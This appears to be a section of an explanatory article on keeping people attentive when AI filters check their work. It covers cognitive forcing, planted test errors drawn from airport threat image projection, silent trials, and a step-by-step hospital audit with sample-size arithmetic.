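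The main drawback of judging first is therefore that people ignore good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that in earlier studies, experts who decided first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, doctors who answered first scored no better overall than those who saw the model's diagnoses first. Judging first probably makes most sense where wrong advice is common or very harmful.

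### Making people reason before they accept advice

Judging first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think before they act. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes two other versions for people reviewing an AI's plan. In one, reviewers name an assumption behind a step, and in the other, they say what would happen if the most important step failed.

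*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. The researchers expected people to follow wrong advice less often but to like the interface less. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that making people decide before they saw the recommendation did reduce overreliance, and that participants disliked it.

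That later study tried a similar step in a writing task, with a worse result. Having people write their own response before seeing the AI's did not offset the harm from material the AI had invented. People also relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first, perhaps to make up for the extra effort when they did. The researchers recommend adding the step only when the AI is not highly confident. This would help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which was barely true of one model in the restaurant experiment.

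Amoei and colleagues cite an older null result, a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

Even a successful version would probably do little about complacency because, like the training in Skitka's second experiment, it can make people question a flag but not notice a missing one.

### Interrupting only for severe flags

Interrupting people only for severe flags, and listing the rest for later, should reduce alert fatigue and leave more time for the warnings that matter. The Kenyan clinic tool's red and yellow alerts work roughly this way, and PRAIM's program also interrupted radiologists very rarely. Both had some success, but neither study compared its design with one that interrupted for every flag, so the evidence is only indirect.

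The drawback is that people read fewer of the flags about minor errors, and a serious error with the wrong label may sit in the list for days. The method also depends on informative labels, as does sorting flags by how suspicious they are, and the Kenyan tool's verdicts on the choice of tests were a poor guide to errors. A team should check how often the waiting flags point to serious errors, and someone has to be responsible for reading them.

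### Planting known errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Planting known errors in the work makes errors less rare and shows whether people are still paying attention.

Airports have long done this with threat image projection. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the security officer presses the alarm button, the system reveals the fake, and the officer checks the bag again without it. Airports use the results to decide who needs more training.

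Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 100 planted images per officer were enough to compare officers roughly, as long as the images were not too easy. A score used to assign remedial training should be more reliable, and reaching that reliability took between 159 and 324 images per officer, depending on the period.

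Officers who scored higher on the planted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. They caught 79% of those items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A score of 90% on planted threats therefore doesn't mean an officer would catch 90% of real ones.

Some planted images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to matter less than one would expect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), officers found badly aligned threats easier to detect, but removing that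 flaw would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

These studies support planted threats as a way to measure performance. They don't show that planting improves detection, because they had no comparison group without planted threats. The evidence for improvement comes mostly from laboratory studies.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted targets, with feedback, to 250 ordinary trials helped the students find more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. But when students had to look for both T and O, and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. A later experiment with eye tracking may explain this, because students looked first at letters that resembled the target the researchers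 had planted most often and did not search more of the display.

If the same holds for documents, planting left-right errors could make radiologists better at catching those errors without helping them notice a missing diagnosis. It might even draw their attention away from other errors, although the students found the unplanted letter about as often as before.

Chen and Howe compared planting targets with double reading at equal workload. In their experiments, 4% of ordinary images contained a target. In one condition, people worked in pairs and both read every image. In the other condition, only one person read each ordinary image, and the time saved was spent on images with planted targets. Planting led people to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with targets from images without. Chen and Howe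 had hoped to follow up with a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

Their participants were not radiologists, and the stimuli were letters and blurred discs. Even a clear benefit might have been impractical, because roughly two of every five images had to be fake, compared with about one in 35 at the airport. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve the search for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

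For text filters, planting errors is therefore better supported as a test than as a way to keep people alert. A hospital would also need to remove every planted error, including those nobody noticed, before a report reached a patient. The errors must also be hard enough to find. When Litvak first planted errors in psychology papers, the models found them so easily that the test was useless, and Litvak had to delete information as well as insert mistakes to make it harder.

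Planted errors can also show whether overlooked mistakes affect what people do. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But after seeing the faulty outputs, they revised only 21% of their own ratings, and only 17% of those revisions went in the wrong direction. Many experts who did not object to an error were therefore not misled by it.

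### Running silently before launch

In a silent trial, the filter checks real work as it comes in, but the people doing the work can't see its flags. The team later compares the flags with the errors found by then. This protects against installing a filter that is accurate on a prepared test set but not on real work.

*The silent trial* describes a model that performed much worse in a silent trial than in development. The model predicted which infants had a blocked and swollen kidney. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen infant with the condition a higher score than one without it. The AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the original data. After the researchers corrected for this, the AUC reached 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of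 silent data.

Hospitals can test a check in a silent trial, with its output hidden from clinicians, without changing anyone's routine. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team first ran its software this way, then used the results to choose the software's settings. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, notes that researchers define and report silent trials in very different ways and have no formal guidance to follow, so a vendor's statement that its product passed one may not mean much without the details.

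A silent trial also delays any benefit, which could matter for patients like the one in Nairobi whose red alerts nobody could see. If the filter finds an error that people never discover, the comparison will wrongly count it as a false alarm. Because nobody sees the flags, the trial also cannot show whether people would act on them or become less careful.

### An audit, step by step

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that covers both the model and the people. A hospital could adapt it to a filter as follows.

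1. Collect a random sample of the hospital's own cases and record what clinicians decided without the model.
2. Fix the model version and instructions, then run the filter on the same cases.
3. Have experts establish the correct answer for every case, including those the filter did not flag.
4. Sort the cases into the four groups in the table below.
5. Repeat the exercise with clinicians using the tool, preferably on new cases they can't remember.
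6. After launch, keep checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged work.

| | Filter right | Filter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | Nothing to correct | A false alarm could lead to a new error |
| **Person wrong** | A flag could lead to a correction | Both miss the error |

An overall accuracy score doesn't show these differences. Two models can both be right 90% of the time, even if one catches most of the clinicians' mistakes and the other gets the same cases wrong as the clinicians. Step 5 is necessary because the table shows only how many errors the filter could help correct. People may correct far fewer, as the red alerts in Nairobi showed.

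It is hard to find enough errors to measure a filter's false-negative rate precisely. If 1% of items contain a serious error, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10. If the filter misses 2 of them, its measured false-negative rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%. Even if it caught all 10, its true false-negative rate could be above 25%. Amoei and colleagues therefore treat 1,000 cases as a minimum for seeing events this rare at all.

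To estimate a false-negative rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 errors

and therefore about 24,600 items. Accepting a margin of 10 points reduces this to about 62 errors, or 6,200 items.

Checking unflagged work after launch has the same difficulty. Suppose a filter reads 20,000 items and flags 1,150, of which 160 contain real errors. Reviewers then read 1,000 of the 18,850 unflagged items and find 2 errors. At that rate, the filter missed about 38 errors in total, which gives a sensitivity of 81%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 97%. If reviewers instead read 5,000 unflagged items and found 10 errors, the range would narrow to roughly 70% to 90%.

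Reading unflagged work also lets people correct what the filter missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show why a team might keep some ordinary checks even with a very good filter.

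Measuring whether people and the model fail together can take even more cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model when shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. With the error rates in their worked example, a person and model whose errors were independent would pass clearly in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The smaller audit can still be enough to reject a bad match, as it was for the pair in their example, whose shared errors were 2.1 times as common as expected from independent errors.

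### What happens when the model changes?

Most organisations may be unable to afford such an audit, and the vendor may replace the model soon after it ends. Having radiologists spend one minute on each of 20,000 reports would cost about $95,000 at the pay assumed in the proofreading test, not counting any second opinions.

Hospitals could respond by auditing less and using the filter more narrowly. Amoei and colleagues suggest that if a model makes too many of the same errors as clinicians on some kinds of case, the hospital can use it only on the others. A hospital could also start with the errors most likely to cause serious harm, though these are often the rarest.

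Much of the work can also be reused. The correct answers and the clinicians' original decisions stay the same when the model changes, so a hospital can run the new version on the stored cases and have experts examine only the results that differ. This works only if the vendor has not used those cases to improve the model. The hospital would still have to repeat the part with clinicians from time to time, because they may respond differently to a filter that raises more flags or explains them better.

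Contracts can also help. Amoei and colleagues recommend that buyers demand access to logs and the right to test a product silently, and that named staff have the power to pause it. They would require a new audit after any material version change. This makes sense even for an upgrade, because a more accurate version may not catch more of what people miss, as the comparison of two versions of Transpara showed.

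Amoei and colleagues concede that repeated audits will be hardest where vendors update often. They haven't tested their procedure in a working hospital, so its cost in practice is unknown. A clinic that can't afford to repeat even a small audit would do better to insist on a fixed version of the model than to accept every upgrade without checking it.
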